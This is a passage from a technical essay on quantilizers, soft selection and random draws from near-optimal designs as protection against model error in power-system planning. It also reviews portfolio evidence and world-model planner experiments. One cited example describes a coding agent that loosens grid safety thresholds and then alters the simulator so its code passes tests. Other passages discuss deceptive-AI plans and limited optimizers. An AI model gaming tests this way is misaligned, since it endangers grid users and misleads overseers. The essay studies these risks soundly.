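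The bound holds even if some designs have larger errors than others, or if errors depend on true cost, as long as the errors in the base, taken together, meet the condition. It also applies to soft selection, with the KL divergence in place of $\log(1/q)$. Jain and colleagues give a more exact result for normal errors that are independent of true cost. As the number of candidates grows, the average error that soft selection exploits approaches $\sigma^2/\theta$, while for best-of-N selection it keeps growing. If $\sigma$ and the temperature $\theta$ are both 2% of total cost, the limit is also 2%.

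Knowing only the typical size of the errors is not enough. Jain and colleagues quote an earlier theorem about every rule that draws candidates from a base and sees only their scores and base probabilities. If the root-mean-square error across the base is $\sigma$, there is always some assignment of true costs for which the rule does worse than a chosen benchmark by at least

$$\tfrac14\,\sigma\sqrt{C}$$

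Here $C$, the coverage coefficient, measures how rare the benchmark's designs are in the base. If the benchmark is a random draw from the truly best fraction $q$ of designs, $C$ equals $1/q$. With an error of 2% and a benchmark of the best 1%, the loss is at least 5% of total cost. The loss is this large because a typical error of 2% may mean that one design in 100 has an error of 20% and the rest have none. If the errors are normally distributed, soft selection comes within a constant factor of this limit at a temperature of $\sigma/\sqrt{C}$. But the planner rarely knows $C$, and soft selection needs exponentially more candidates as the temperature falls.

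### When optimizing or imitating is safer

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks which rule has the best worst-case guarantee. The answer depends on which direction the model can be badly wrong in. Carey uses human demonstrations as the base distribution and assumes they are not too bad on average. For planning, this means that the true cost of base designs exceeds their modeled cost by at most $k$ on average. Sampling directly from the base distribution amounts to imitating the people who gave the demonstrations.

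| Known limit on the error | Rule with the best guarantee | Expected true cost is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Model overstates no design's cost by more than $c$ | Quantilizer | $E_q[M] + k/q + c\,(1-q)/q$ |
| Model understates no design's cost by more than $c$ | Exact optimizer or plain draw, whichever is lower | $M^* + c$ or $E_\gamma[M] + k$ |
| None | Plain draw | $E_\gamma[M] + k$ |

The quantilizer needs a limit on overstatement because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the base average. Suppose that half the designs cost a billion more than the model estimates and half cost a billion less. The model's average estimate over the base is exactly right, so $k$ is zero. But if the half with hidden costs looks cheaper, a 50% quantilizer draws only from that half, and its choice costs a billion more than estimated. Without a limit on the size of the errors, this loss has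 no limit either. Only a plain draw from the base ensures that the errors still cancel on average.

The guarantee weakens if the model overstates costs even slightly. With $k$ at 1% of total cost and $q$ at 10%, the hidden cost is at most 10% if the model never overstates costs, but 28% if it can overstate them by 2%.

If there is a limit to how much the model understates any design's cost, the exact optimizer can lose at most that amount. A quantilizer could lose just as much, because the designs it never draws might be the ones that keep the base average acceptable, and its modeled cost is also higher. So a planner who is confident that no design's cost is understated by more than 5% gets a better guarantee from the exact optimizer than from any quantilizer with $q$ below one.

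Both kinds of error occur in power system models. Leaving out factors such as transmission losses, reserve requirements and public opposition mostly makes designs look too cheap, and the quantilizer is suited to that kind of error. Errors in technology prices can make designs look too cheap or too expensive. Carey's experiments, with three simulated control tasks and games, gave mixed results.

These guarantees require a random draw, as shown by a theorem that Carey credits to Taylor. A rule that can return a design with zero probability under the base distribution has no worst-case guarantee, because the condition on that distribution does not limit the harm in that design. When capacities vary continuously and the base distribution is smooth, every individual design has zero probability. Any rule that returns one fixed design therefore has no worst-case guarantee, even if it minimizes a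 weighted sum of modeled cost and distance from familiar designs.

That argument assumes the worst case for where the flaws are. Alex Altair's *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) asks why a planner shouldn't always take the option at the 99th percentile, or at least exclude the very top of the ranking. This would work in the example with 0.1% flawed designs. All the flaws are in the cheapest thousandth of the base, so taking the design at the 5% mark is certain to avoid them, while a 10% quantilizer returns a flawed design 1% of the time.

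But if the flawed designs lie around the 5% mark, the fixed choice is always flawed, whereas the quantilizer still returns a flawed design at most 1% of the time. Someone replying to Altair pointed out that a planner who knows the distributions of true value and error can calculate the best percentile and should always take it. However, small mistakes about those distributions, particularly the error distribution, can change the result a lot. A planner who randomizes doesn't need to know where in the ranking the flaws are.

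### A fixed slack or a fixed fraction

If a flaw lowers modeled cost by more than the slack, the near-optimal set may contain only flawed designs, as in the earlier example of gross mistakes. A quantilizer selects from the top-ranked designs that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution, so its selection set includes sound designs whenever the flawed ones have a total base probability below $q$.

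Fixed fractions have the opposite weakness. If only 1% of the base designs are good, a 10% quantilizer picks a poor one at least nine times in ten, while a slack would exclude the poor ones. A planner can check for both problems by plotting the modeled costs of the base designs. A few designs with costs far below the rest suggest a flaw (or a real discovery), and an engineer should look at them before the planner chooses at random.

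*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a guarantee for a uniform draw above a threshold. In the setting that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study, an agent moves between states that each display a reward, and some of the displays are false. The agent visits every state, then goes to a random one among those that display at least $\delta$, and stays there. If displayed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share $a$ of the states is corrupt, at most $a/(1-\delta)$ of the accepted states are corrupt. All the others really have a reward of at least $\delta$, so

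$$\text{average true reward} \;\ge\; \delta\left(1 - \frac{a}{1-\delta}\right)$$

The best threshold is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{a}$. If 1% of states are corrupt, the agent should accept the top 10%, and its average true reward is at least 0.81. If 0.01% are corrupt, it should accept the top 1%, for an average of at least 0.98. The rule works because the agent accepts many more states than could be corrupt. A slack of 1% in a planning model does not guarantee this.

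A uniform draw from the near-optimal set is a quantilizer whose base is uniform over some larger set and whose $q$ is the share of the larger set's volume that lies within the slack. In a linear planning model with six capacities, the set within 1% of the minimum may have as little as a millionth of the volume of the set within 10%, because it may be a tenth as wide in each of the six directions. A uniform draw from the 1% set could then make some designs a million times as likely as a uniform draw from the 10% set would. With hundreds of capacities, the factor can become so large that the guarantee is useless.

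### Where the base distribution comes from

The $1/q$ guarantee compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it offers little protection if the base often produces flawed designs. If 20% of base designs share a flaw and appear to cost less than all the others, a 10% quantilizer returns a flawed design every time.

Past human designs are the natural source for the base. Many have been built and operated, so their real costs and failures are on record. But the total number is small, and most come from grids with large coal, gas or nuclear plants, so they would violate the constraints of a fully renewable system. New proposals from engineers would meet the constraints, but nobody has observed their true cost. The engineers may also have used the same planning software or cost tables, in which case one wrong price would affect the whole base.

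According to MIRI, another difficulty arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The base may be acceptable on average only because great successes offset disasters, and a quantilizer may keep most of the disasters but not the successes.

Uniform sampling avoids relying on human habits, but the modeler still has to decide what to sample uniformly. If total wind capacity can be anything from 0 to 10 GW, a uniform draw gives less than 1 GW 10% of the time. If the modeler splits the region in two and keeps the 10 GW limit on the total, a uniform draw over the two capacities gives a total below 1 GW only 1% of the time, because there are more ways to divide a large total. The physical system is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the modeler represents it.

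The feasible set of a planning model may also be unbounded, since adding unnecessary turbines keeps a system feasible. A uniform distribution then requires an upper limit on each capacity. With six capacities, raising these limits from twice to ten times a typical design's capacity makes the space about 16,000 times as large, and nearly all the new designs are wasteful. A planner would need a very small $q$ to find anything useful, so the factor $1/q$ would be very large.

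As a compromise, a planner could use runs of the model itself as the base. Neumann and Brown's study of uncertain prices produced one least-cost design for each of 500 sets of prices, and the planner could rank these designs by cost at the central prices. All 500 would be sensible, and no single price error would affect them all equally. However, exact optimization produced every design, and an omission from the model, such as a missing reserve requirement, would affect them all.

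For AI systems, Jermyn considers a base learned from human behavior, such as a language model prompted to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might imitate a person who only believes they are good. Asking for an unusually capable person would give better plans but also make a bad outcome more likely. As $q$ gets smaller, the quantilizer selects outputs less and less typical of people, and Jermyn worries that these could include the plans of a deceptive AI. A commenter on the post thinks this trade-off matters less than whether the training data was safe. Another points out that the guarantee fails if there is no limit on hidden harm, and Jermyn doubts that useful limits exist.

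Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, remarks that language models can count as quantilizers over human text, but with a $q$ as small as the probability that a person would write the given prompt. Most long prompts are extremely improbable, so the guarantee is very weak.

A learned base has a further problem, even if the people it imitates are completely trustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that maximize a reward but incur a KL penalty for departing from a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. They prove that when the predictor is Bayesian, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system, and they found evidence in a language model experiment that the problem could matter in practice.

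The same concern applies to quantilizers. An uncertain predictor gives some probability to actions that the trusted person would never take. If it gives 1% to reckless designs that no engineer would propose, and those designs look cheapest, a 1% quantilizer always returns one of them. The guarantee still holds relative to the predictor, but it doesn't protect against designs the engineers would never propose. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

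### Drawing again

People who dislike the result of a lottery are tempted to run it again. If a planner draws $k$ designs from a quantilizer and keeps a favorite, a design can win only if it appears in at least one of the draws. Its probability is therefore at most $k$ times what it was for a single draw:

$$P(x) \le \frac{k}{q}\,\gamma(x)$$

In the example with 0.1% flawed designs, a single draw from a 10% quantilizer is flawed 1% of the time. With 20 draws, the chance that at least one is flawed is 18%, and the bound is 20%. If the planner keeps the draw with the lowest modeled cost, the chance of building a flawed design is also 18%. As the number of draws grows, the procedure becomes an exact optimizer again.

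The damage depends on how the planner picks the favorite. Choosing by something unrelated to the flaw, such as the color of the turbines, leaves the chance at 1%. Politicians who reject draws until they get a cheap plan, or one with no lines through their districts, may be selecting for what the model gets wrong. To prevent this, the planner could announce the base, the value of $q$ and a public source of random numbers before the draw. If people need a choice of five plans, the planner can make $q$ five times as large and keep the original factor.

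### Decisions in sequence

Power systems grow in stages, and a planner may choose again each year. Suppose that the planner uses a quantilizer at each of $T$ steps. The probability of a sequence of choices is the product of the probabilities at the individual steps, and each may be up to $1/q$ times its base value. So a whole sequence can be up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T$$

times as likely as in the base. For $q = 0.5$ and 20 steps, the factor is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

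A hypothetical electric utility decides every year whether to reinforce a transmission line or postpone the work. In the base, which reflects how engineers decide, each option has a 50% chance every year, independently of previous years. One year's delay does little harm, but 20 in a row lead to a blackout. Engineers would postpone the work 20 times in a row in about one in a million cases. If postponing always looks cheaper in the current year's accounts, a 50% quantilizer postpones every time and is certain to cause the blackout, even though engineers would make each of those decisions half the time.

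If a planner instead ranks complete 20-year plans and draws from the cheapest half, no plan becomes more than twice as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the chance of 20 delays is at most two in a million. This requires a base distribution over entire plans, which is harder to get than one over single decisions. It also makes responding to new information harder, because a plan can include rules such as "reinforce the line if demand exceeds 5 GW" only if they are written in from the start.

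The factor does not compound if the harms from each step add up and earlier choices don't affect the options or harms at later steps. The total expected harm is then still at most $1/q$ times that of the base. Decisions about unconnected towns may come close to meeting these conditions, but decisions about a single grid usually don't, because one year's construction changes what is needed the next year.

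### The limited-optimizer objection

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just optimizers limited to sending a short message. In a long public list of random draws from the base distribution, about one entry in every $1/q$ lies in the best fraction $q$. An optimizer can therefore usually find such an entry early in the list and send its position in roughly $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. This means an optimizer limited to messages of that length does about as well as a quantilizer. The message takes 3.3 bits when $q = 10\%$ and 20 bits when $q$ is one in a million.

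The converse also holds if the base gives every $n$-bit instruction a probability of around $2^{-n}$. A quantilizer with that value of $q$ then performs at least about as well as the best of these instructions. Many AI safety researchers doubt that narrowing the output of a powerful optimizer makes it safe. If they are right, the objection goes, quantilizers are not safe either.

The equivalence holds for performance, but the safety of a short message depends on what it can select. If the list contains engineers' designs, a 25% quantilizer corresponds to an optimizer that sends two bits, enough to choose among four of those designs. Even a malicious optimizer could do no worse than pick the worst of the four. With a uniform base, a useful $q$ is so small that the message has to be much longer. Twenty bits are enough to set each of six capacities to any of ten levels, which gives the optimizer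 nearly complete control of the small power system.

The two systems may also work differently inside. A powerful optimizer might predict how its message would influence its readers, but a program that draws designs from a list and scores them doesn't need to.

MIRI addresses a related worry, that an AI system with a modest target might reach it by building another system that maximizes. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. The worry doesn't apply to a planner that can only output a list of capacities, but it does apply to an AI agent that can also write and run software.

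In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason to think that limiting optimization can be worthwhile. They prove, for an abstract model, that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective does worse than one that knows nothing about its environment, unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Because protective shutdowns cause most outages, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random could hardly get a code change accepted.

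They also show that soft selection from a suitable base can beat the uninformed agent, however little information the objective contains, as long as some of the base policies are truly better than others. The theorem proves that some objective and some degree of optimization achieve this, but it gives no way to find them. The first result assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are statistically independent. The *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For a planner with 1,000 candidate designs and a cost model, the rule takes a few lines of code, but finding 1,000 trustworthy designs is harder.

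## How much value random selection gives up

The slack limits the extra modeled cost of a plan drawn at random from the near-optimal set. That extra cost averages at most half the slack when there is a single capacity to choose, but it can average nearly all of the slack when there are many.

### Why a uniform draw uses most of the slack

Suppose that the cheapest design is a single corner and that modeled cost rises in a straight line in every direction away from it. The designs that use at most half of the slack then form a copy of the near-optimal set, shrunk toward the corner to half its length in each dimension. With two capacities the copy has a quarter of the area, and with $d$ capacities it has $2^{-d}$ of the volume. In general, a share $t^d$ of the volume uses at most a fraction $t$ of the slack, so the average fraction that a uniform draw uses is

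$$\int_0^1 (1-t^d)\,dt = \frac{d}{d+1}$$

If the minimum is the bottom of a smooth bowl, cost rises with the square of the distance from it. The designs that use at most a fraction $t$ of the slack then fill a copy of the allowed region scaled by $\sqrt{t}$ in each of its $d$ dimensions, which has a share $t^{d/2}$ of the volume. A design drawn uniformly from the region therefore uses $d/(d+2)$ of the slack on average.

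| Capacities drawn | Average share of slack used, corner | Average share, bowl | Share that 99% of draws exceed, corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| 6 | 86% | 75% | 46% |
| 50 | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 166 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97% |

The last row matches the 166 combinations of technology and location in the Bangalore model. A 1% quantilizer with a uniform base over the near-optimal set would pick only from the cheapest 1% of these draws. With 50 capacities near a corner, it would still use 89% of the slack on average.

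Real planning models probably lie between the two shapes. A linear program has a corner at the optimum, but the slope of its cost changes at so many points that over larger distances it resembles a bowl. In Neumann and Brown's European model, a slack of 1% allowed a third of the solar capacity to be dropped, and dropping all of it took 10%. If the cost had kept rising as it does near a corner, dropping all of it would have taken only 3%. In a bowl, ten times the slack allows a change about 3.2 times as large, which is close to the threefold change in the solar figures.

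Other constraints can lower the average but cannot raise it above $d/(d+1)$. This is because the lowest cost of a system with given capacities is a convex function of those capacities, as Hajikazemi and Steinke note for linear models. Moving a design partway toward the optimum therefore cuts its excess cost at least in proportion, so shrinking the whole set of near-optimal designs toward the optimum by some factor keeps it within that fraction of the slack. Dabbene, Shcherbakov and Polyak, in *A Randomized Cutting Plane Method with Probabilistic Geometric Convergence*, prove the same limit for any convex set with a linear cost, along with a lower limit of $1/(d+1)$ of the cost range. The geometry goes back to Minkowski and Radon. Feldman (2026), in *Arranging convex bodies for maximum intersection volume*, gives a proof and shows that only cones reach the limit.

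The average is near the lower limit only if a large face of designs ties exactly for the lowest cost and the set narrows as cost rises. Partial ties lower the average less. If only 10 of 50 capacities affect the cost and the other 40 can vary freely within fixed limits, the average near a corner is $10/11$, or 91%.

The planner also chooses which variables to draw at random. If a draw in the small power system covered hourly operation as well as the six capacities, and 10,000 variables could vary independently, the average draw near a corner would leave 0.01% of the slack unused. Part of the money would be spent on running the equipment inefficiently. The planner can avoid this by drawing only the six capacities and using the solver to optimize hourly operation.

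### Drawing more designs and keeping the cheapest

Taking the best of several draws recovers little of the money that random selection gives up. With 50 capacities near a corner, the best of 100 draws uses 90% of the slack on average, and the best of a million uses 75%. Reducing that to half takes around $10^{15}$ draws. Dabbene and colleagues show that the number of draws needed for a given precision can grow exponentially with the dimension. Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, find the same for one of the easiest problems, optimizing a linear function over a ball. In ten dimensions, it takes 8.9 million draws to have a 95% chance of coming within 5% of the best value.

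Dabbene and colleagues propose a more efficient method, which discards every design that costs more than the best draw so far and draws again from the rest. With 50 capacities and one draw per round, about 117 rounds reduce the average excess to a tenth of the slack. But this is an optimization algorithm that uses random numbers, so if a flawed design looks cheapest, the method will converge on it as surely as an ordinary solver would.

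### Where published samplers put their points

Researchers who map near-optimal energy designs rarely draw uniformly from the whole set. According to Turan and colleagues, most methods repeatedly minimize or maximize a weighted mix of capacities under a cost cap. Such a search normally stops at the cap, so its designs cost as much as the cap allows. The least-wind design in the small power system, for example, costs 5% more than the minimum because the cap was 5%. A design picked at random from a published list of such alternatives would therefore cost more, on average, than one drawn uniformly from the whole set.

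Other methods, such as that of Pedersen and colleagues, first map the boundary and then sample inside it, which takes little enough computation to produce 500,000 designs. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* does the same with five capacities and a slack of 10%. It divides the set into simplexes, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and draws random weighted averages of their corners. The result is uniform over the whole set only if the sampler picks each simplex in proportion to its volume. The cheapest design was not typical of the roughly one million sampled, as expected from the geometry. Of a million uniform draws in five dimensions, about 10 would lie within 1% of the minimum cost if the set were shaped like a corner, and about 3,000 if it were shaped like a bowl.

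Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, took a third approach for Longyearbyen, a small Arctic settlement moving away from coal. They solved their model 56,050 times at many levels of slack between 0 and 125%, so that the designs would fill the interior as well as the boundary. If a planner first picks a slack level at random, with every level from zero to the maximum equally likely, and then picks a design within that slack, the average excess is at most half the maximum, whatever the dimension. But this method makes designs near the modeled optimum far more likely than a uniform draw from all the designs would, so it gives up much of the protection against errors there.

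Methods that map the full boundary can handle only about eight to ten capacities. A uniform draw uses 80% to 89% of the slack with eight capacities, compared with 96% to 98% with 50. But the solver still chooses the rest of the design, such as the location of each turbine, and can exploit errors in those choices as before.

### Choosing from a list of good designs

The loss is smaller when the base distribution favors cheap designs. Suppose the modeled costs of 1,000 candidate designs are spread evenly between the minimum and 5% above it. A 10% quantilizer picks from the cheapest 100, so its choice costs 0.25% more than the minimum on average. If the base were instead uniform over 50 capacities, with the same 5% slack, the average near a corner would be about 4.7% above the minimum. The factor $1/q$ is ten in both cases.

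A list of real human designs may not be that good. Vågerö and colleagues cite a study of the United Kingdom in which the actual system deviated from the cost optimum by 9% to 24%. If the cheapest design in the base is 9% above the modeled minimum, any design a quantilizer picks from that base costs at least 9% more than the minimum.

In their own experiment in March 2024, 126 people in Longyearbyen used five sliders to design an energy system. The submitted designs cost 81% more than the minimum on average, although the median participant, when asked directly, would accept only 15% more. The extra cost was not all waste, because many participants wanted lower emissions or less dependence on imports. Some may also have expected the Norwegian government to pay. But a planner who used such designs as a trusted base would have to pay for those preferences too.

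### The price of soft selection

Soft selection has a simple upper limit on its loss. Among all probability distributions over $N$ designs, it minimizes expected modeled cost minus the temperature $\theta$ times the entropy $H$, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives this for language models, with scores to maximize in place of costs. Always choosing the cheapest design has a cost of $M^*$ and an entropy of zero, so soft selection must satisfy $E[M] - \theta H \le M^*$. Entropy is at most $\log N$, which gives

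$$E[M] - M^* \;\le\; \theta H \;\le\; \theta \log N$$

With 1,000 equally weighted designs and a temperature of 0.05% of cost, the upper bound on the average loss is 0.35%. The actual worst case is a loss of 0.22%, which occurs when one design is 0.27% cheaper than 999 tied ones. If the modeled costs are spread evenly over a range of 5%, the average loss is about 0.05%.

With a million designs, the limit doubles to 0.69%. If the base weights are unequal, $\log N$ becomes $\log(1/\gamma(x^*))$, where $\gamma(x^*)$ is the base probability of the cheapest design.

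A single draw can lose more value than the average draw. *Multi-Objective Submodular Maximization with Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a bound that implies the chance of losing $\theta\log(N/\eta)$ or more is at most $\eta$. In the example with 1,000 designs, the loss is below 0.58% with probability at least 99%.

For a continuous set of designs, $N$ is infinite and the mean excess again depends on the dimension $d$. *Comparison of Lasserre's measure-based bounds for polynomial optimization* (2017) extends a result by Kalai and Vempala to show that the mean excess is at most $d\theta$ when cost is convex. At the same temperature of 0.05%, the bound is 0.3% for six capacities and 2.5% for 50.

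Giving up this little value provides little protection. If one of the 1,000 designs is flawed and looks 1% cheaper than the others, which are all tied, soft selection at this temperature returns it almost every time. Keeping its chance below 10% requires a temperature of at least 0.21%, at which the general limit on the loss is about 1.5%.

### What the percentages mean in money

Belgium plans to import 20 terawatt-hours of hydrogen a year. The study of import pathways estimates that the cheapest route, a pipeline from Morocco, would cost 91 euros per megawatt-hour, or 1.82 billion euros a year for the full amount. The table applies the losses above to this cost, to the cost of the small power system, and to the 246 billion euros a year that Neumann and Brown's European system costs. Entries are in millions a year, and those for uniform draws are calculated assuming a corner.

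| Rule | Loss | Belgian hydrogen | Small power system | European power system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quantilizer, 1,000 designs evenly within 5% | 0.25% | 5 | 20 | 620 |
| Soft selection, 1,000 designs, temperature 0.05% | at most 0.35% | 6 | 28 | 850 |
| Uniform draw within 1%, 6 capacities | 0.86% | 16 | 69 | 2,110 |
| Uniform draw within 1%, 50 capacities | 0.98% | 18 | 79 | 2,410 |

In the small power system, 79 million comes to about 1.20 per megawatt-hour consumed, so a household that uses 3.5 megawatt-hours a year would pay about 4 more annually.

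Slack matters more than any other choice in the table. The import study uses 10%, which is common in research because researchers want to find out what is possible. For the Belgian pipeline, a uniform draw over its five capacities could cost, on average, up to 152 million euros a year more than the optimum, or 130 million if the set is a bowl. A planner who intends to build the drawn design has good reason to use a much smaller slack, but the set may then lie entirely within the region where the model is wrong.

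### When the modeled loss is real

These figures are all modeled losses. The true loss is smaller when a low modeled cost is partly luck. In the earlier normal model with 100 designs, a random pick from the ten with the lowest modeled costs had a modeled cost 1.6% higher than the winner's, but its true cost was only 0.09% higher.

That discount applies to designs whose order the errors could plausibly reverse, such as one with more wind and another with more solar, but not to equipment that a design doesn't need. In the small power system, a slack of 1% is enough to buy about 0.8 GW of extra wind turbines. If the model overstates the price of wind by a quarter, these turbines cost 65 million a year instead of 81 million, and no plausible price error turns them into a saving. A uniform draw almost always contains some spare equipment, because it almost never lands exactly on the boundary of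 the feasible set, where removing a little capacity would leave demand unmet. The spare capacity may have some value in a bad weather year or as a reserve, if the model leaves those out.

If the model makes the same percentage error for every design in the set, the errors cancel and the modeled loss equals the true loss. If the errors differ, the true loss can be larger. Suppose the cheapest design uses familiar technology and the model understates its cost by 2%, while the other designs rely on newer equipment and the model understates their cost by 3% on average. A randomly chosen design with a modeled premium of 1% would then truly cost about 2% more than the cheapest design, on average.

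### Evidence from investment portfolios

Researchers in finance have long tested whether optimizing on uncertain estimates is worth it. In the standard method, an investor estimates the assets' expected returns, variances and correlations, then calculates the weights that best balance return and risk. The simplest alternative is to put an equal share, $1/N$, into each of $N$ assets without using any estimates.

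DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, in *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), compared equal weights with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets, measuring performance on returns that the models had not used. No model was consistently better than equal weights in risk-adjusted return or in the amount of trading it required. They concluded that estimation error more than cancels the gain from optimizing. Using parameters from the US stock market, they also calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, write that this raises a serious issue about the value of investment theory.

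Kritzman, Page and Turkington (*In Defense of Optimization*, 2010) argue that poor inputs explain why some studies favor equal weights. These studies often estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which can produce implausible forecasts. They found that optimized portfolios usually did better than equally weighted ones when the inputs were simple but sensible. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, 2019) found that investors with modest forecasting ability gained substantially from optimizing, and gained more as they considered more assets.

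None of this shows that a random choice is good. Equal weighting is a fixed rule, and much of its strength comes from spreading the money. If an investor drew the weights uniformly at random, the expected return would be the same as with equal weights, because each asset's average share is still $1/N$. But a typical draw puts far more into some assets than others, so the risk is higher. (A similar argument favors a central power system design over a random one.)

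Stock investing is also only loosely comparable to energy planning. Stock returns are so noisy that even decades of data help little in predicting which share will do best, whereas a planner knows the price of a wind turbine to within perhaps 20%. But more data improves an investor's estimates, while rerunning a planning model does not add a missing constraint. A planner whose model ranks designs somewhat better than chance is in roughly the same position as Allen and colleagues' investors and should usually optimize, unless the top-ranked designs have the largest errors.

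## Experiments with planners that search a learned world model

Researchers in robot planning use planners that search a **learned world model**, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what a sequence of actions will lead to. The researchers can execute any plan in a simulator, including rejected ones, and compare the outcome with the prediction. Someone planning an energy system can't check cost estimates this way, because they can't build the designs they rejected.

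### How a sampling planner works

A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which *Progress-JEPA* (2026) sets out step by step:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence would end, and score it by its distance from the goal.
3. Keep the sequences with the best scores, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and standard deviation of the distribution to those of the elites, and return to step 1.

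After the last round, the planner executes the mean of the elites, the best-scoring action sequences it kept. DINO-WM, a world model that predicts features of camera images, comes with a planner of this kind. For PushT, a block-pushing task, it draws 300 sequences, keeps the best 30 and repeats this 30 times. A related method, MPPI, gives elites with better scores more weight in the average.

These planners draw candidate sequences at random but select among them by score. Each round concentrates the distribution around the sequences that scored best, so the search approximates an exact optimizer and can exploit model error in the same way.

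Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The bad plans exploited a mistake in the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82%.

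Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Evidence from gradient-based planners, which improve a plan in small steps, is also mixed. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), the gap between real and predicted cost grew from 8.6 to 16.7 as one of these planners kept optimizing. But *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that gradient-based and sampling planners overestimated their returns by almost the same amount.

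### Rounding errors that repeat and rounding errors that change

Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, tested whether an error does more damage when it stays the same throughout the search. They studied rounding errors, which they could control exactly. A planner runs its world model thousands of times per decision (45,000 times for DINO-WM on PushT), so engineers try to reduce the compute each run needs by storing numbers with fewer bits. With three bits, a number can take only eight values.

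The usual method rounds each number to the nearest allowed value. If these values are 1 apart, 2.3 always becomes 2. Random rounding, or dither, turns 2.3 into 2 with a probability of 70% and into 3 with a probability of 30%. For spacing $\Delta$ and a random $u$ between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$x \;\to\; \Delta \left\lfloor \frac{x}{\Delta} + u \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The result is correct on average, but the typical (root-mean-square) error for 2.3 is 0.46 instead of 0.3.

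Song and Lee's preferred version uses the same random draws for all candidates and redraws them each time the planner runs the network. Sharing the draws makes the comparison fairer, just as it is fairer to test two power system designs on the same random set of prices. With new draws, a sequence that looked good in one run because of the rounding may not look good in the next.

The experiments covered these models and tasks:

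- TD-MPC2, a world model with 5 million parameters that plans with MPPI, on eight Meta-World tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects, and four tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC), such as making a simulated cheetah run.
- A version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, on the same eight Meta-World tasks.
- DINO-WM, which plans with CEM, on PushT, Wall and a maze.

Song and Lee tested the small TD-MPC2 and DINO-WM at three neighboring bit widths on each task. They call each combination of task and bit width a cell. In every cell, they compared each rounding method with the unrounded model in 90 paired runs for TD-MPC2 or 100 for DINO-WM, using the same starting conditions and planner noise for both runs in a pair. They counted a cell as affected if rounding to nearest caused a statistically clear loss, which happened in 19 Meta-World cells, 12 DMC cells and 5 DINO-WM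 cells. These counts don't show how often ordinary rounding fails in practice, because Song and Lee chose bit widths near the point where it starts to fail.

The table gives the average loss in the 19 affected Meta-World cells, in percentage points of success.

| Rounding method | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| To nearest | 44.6 |
| Random, shared draws kept for a whole episode | 50.1 |
| Random, shared draws kept for one control step | 34.9 |
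| Random, separate draws for each candidate, redrawn each time | 29.2 |
| Random, shared draws, redrawn each time | 4.0 |

All four random methods make rounding errors of the same size in individual numbers. Keeping the shared draws for a whole control step, which includes every round of one search, raises the loss from 4.0 to 34.9 points. Redrawing is not enough if each candidate has separate draws, because in every round some of the 512 candidates score too well by chance, a small-scale form of the optimizer's curse. Rounding to nearest also lost only 4.0 points when Song and Lee shifted the grid of allowed values by a new random amount each time.

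The usual accuracy test, which measures error in predicting the next state, didn't reveal the problem. In 29 of the 36 affected cells, that error was no larger with rounding to nearest than with redrawn rounding. On a pick-and-place task at three bits, the error was 0.22 with rounding to nearest and 0.39 with redrawn rounding, yet rounding to nearest lost 37.8 points and redrawn rounding lost 7.8. The large TD-MPC2 showed the same pattern on all eight tasks. On peg insertion, it lost 98.9 points with rounding to nearest and 4.4 with redrawn rounding.

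Other measures of accuracy did favor redrawn rounding. Song and Lee noticed afterwards that, in every affected Meta-World cell, rounding to nearest gave larger errors in the predicted reward, which the planner uses to rank candidates. Redrawn rounding may therefore help partly by making these predictions more accurate. But greater accuracy can't easily explain why performance collapsed when they kept the same random draws for longer.

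### Evidence that the search follows persistent errors

To see whether the search was exploiting the rounding, Song and Lee compared each candidate's predicted return with the unrounded model's prediction. They averaged the difference over all candidates in the first round and again in the last. If the rounded predictions have risen relative to the unrounded ones by the last round, the search has drifted toward sequences that the rounding makes look better than they are.

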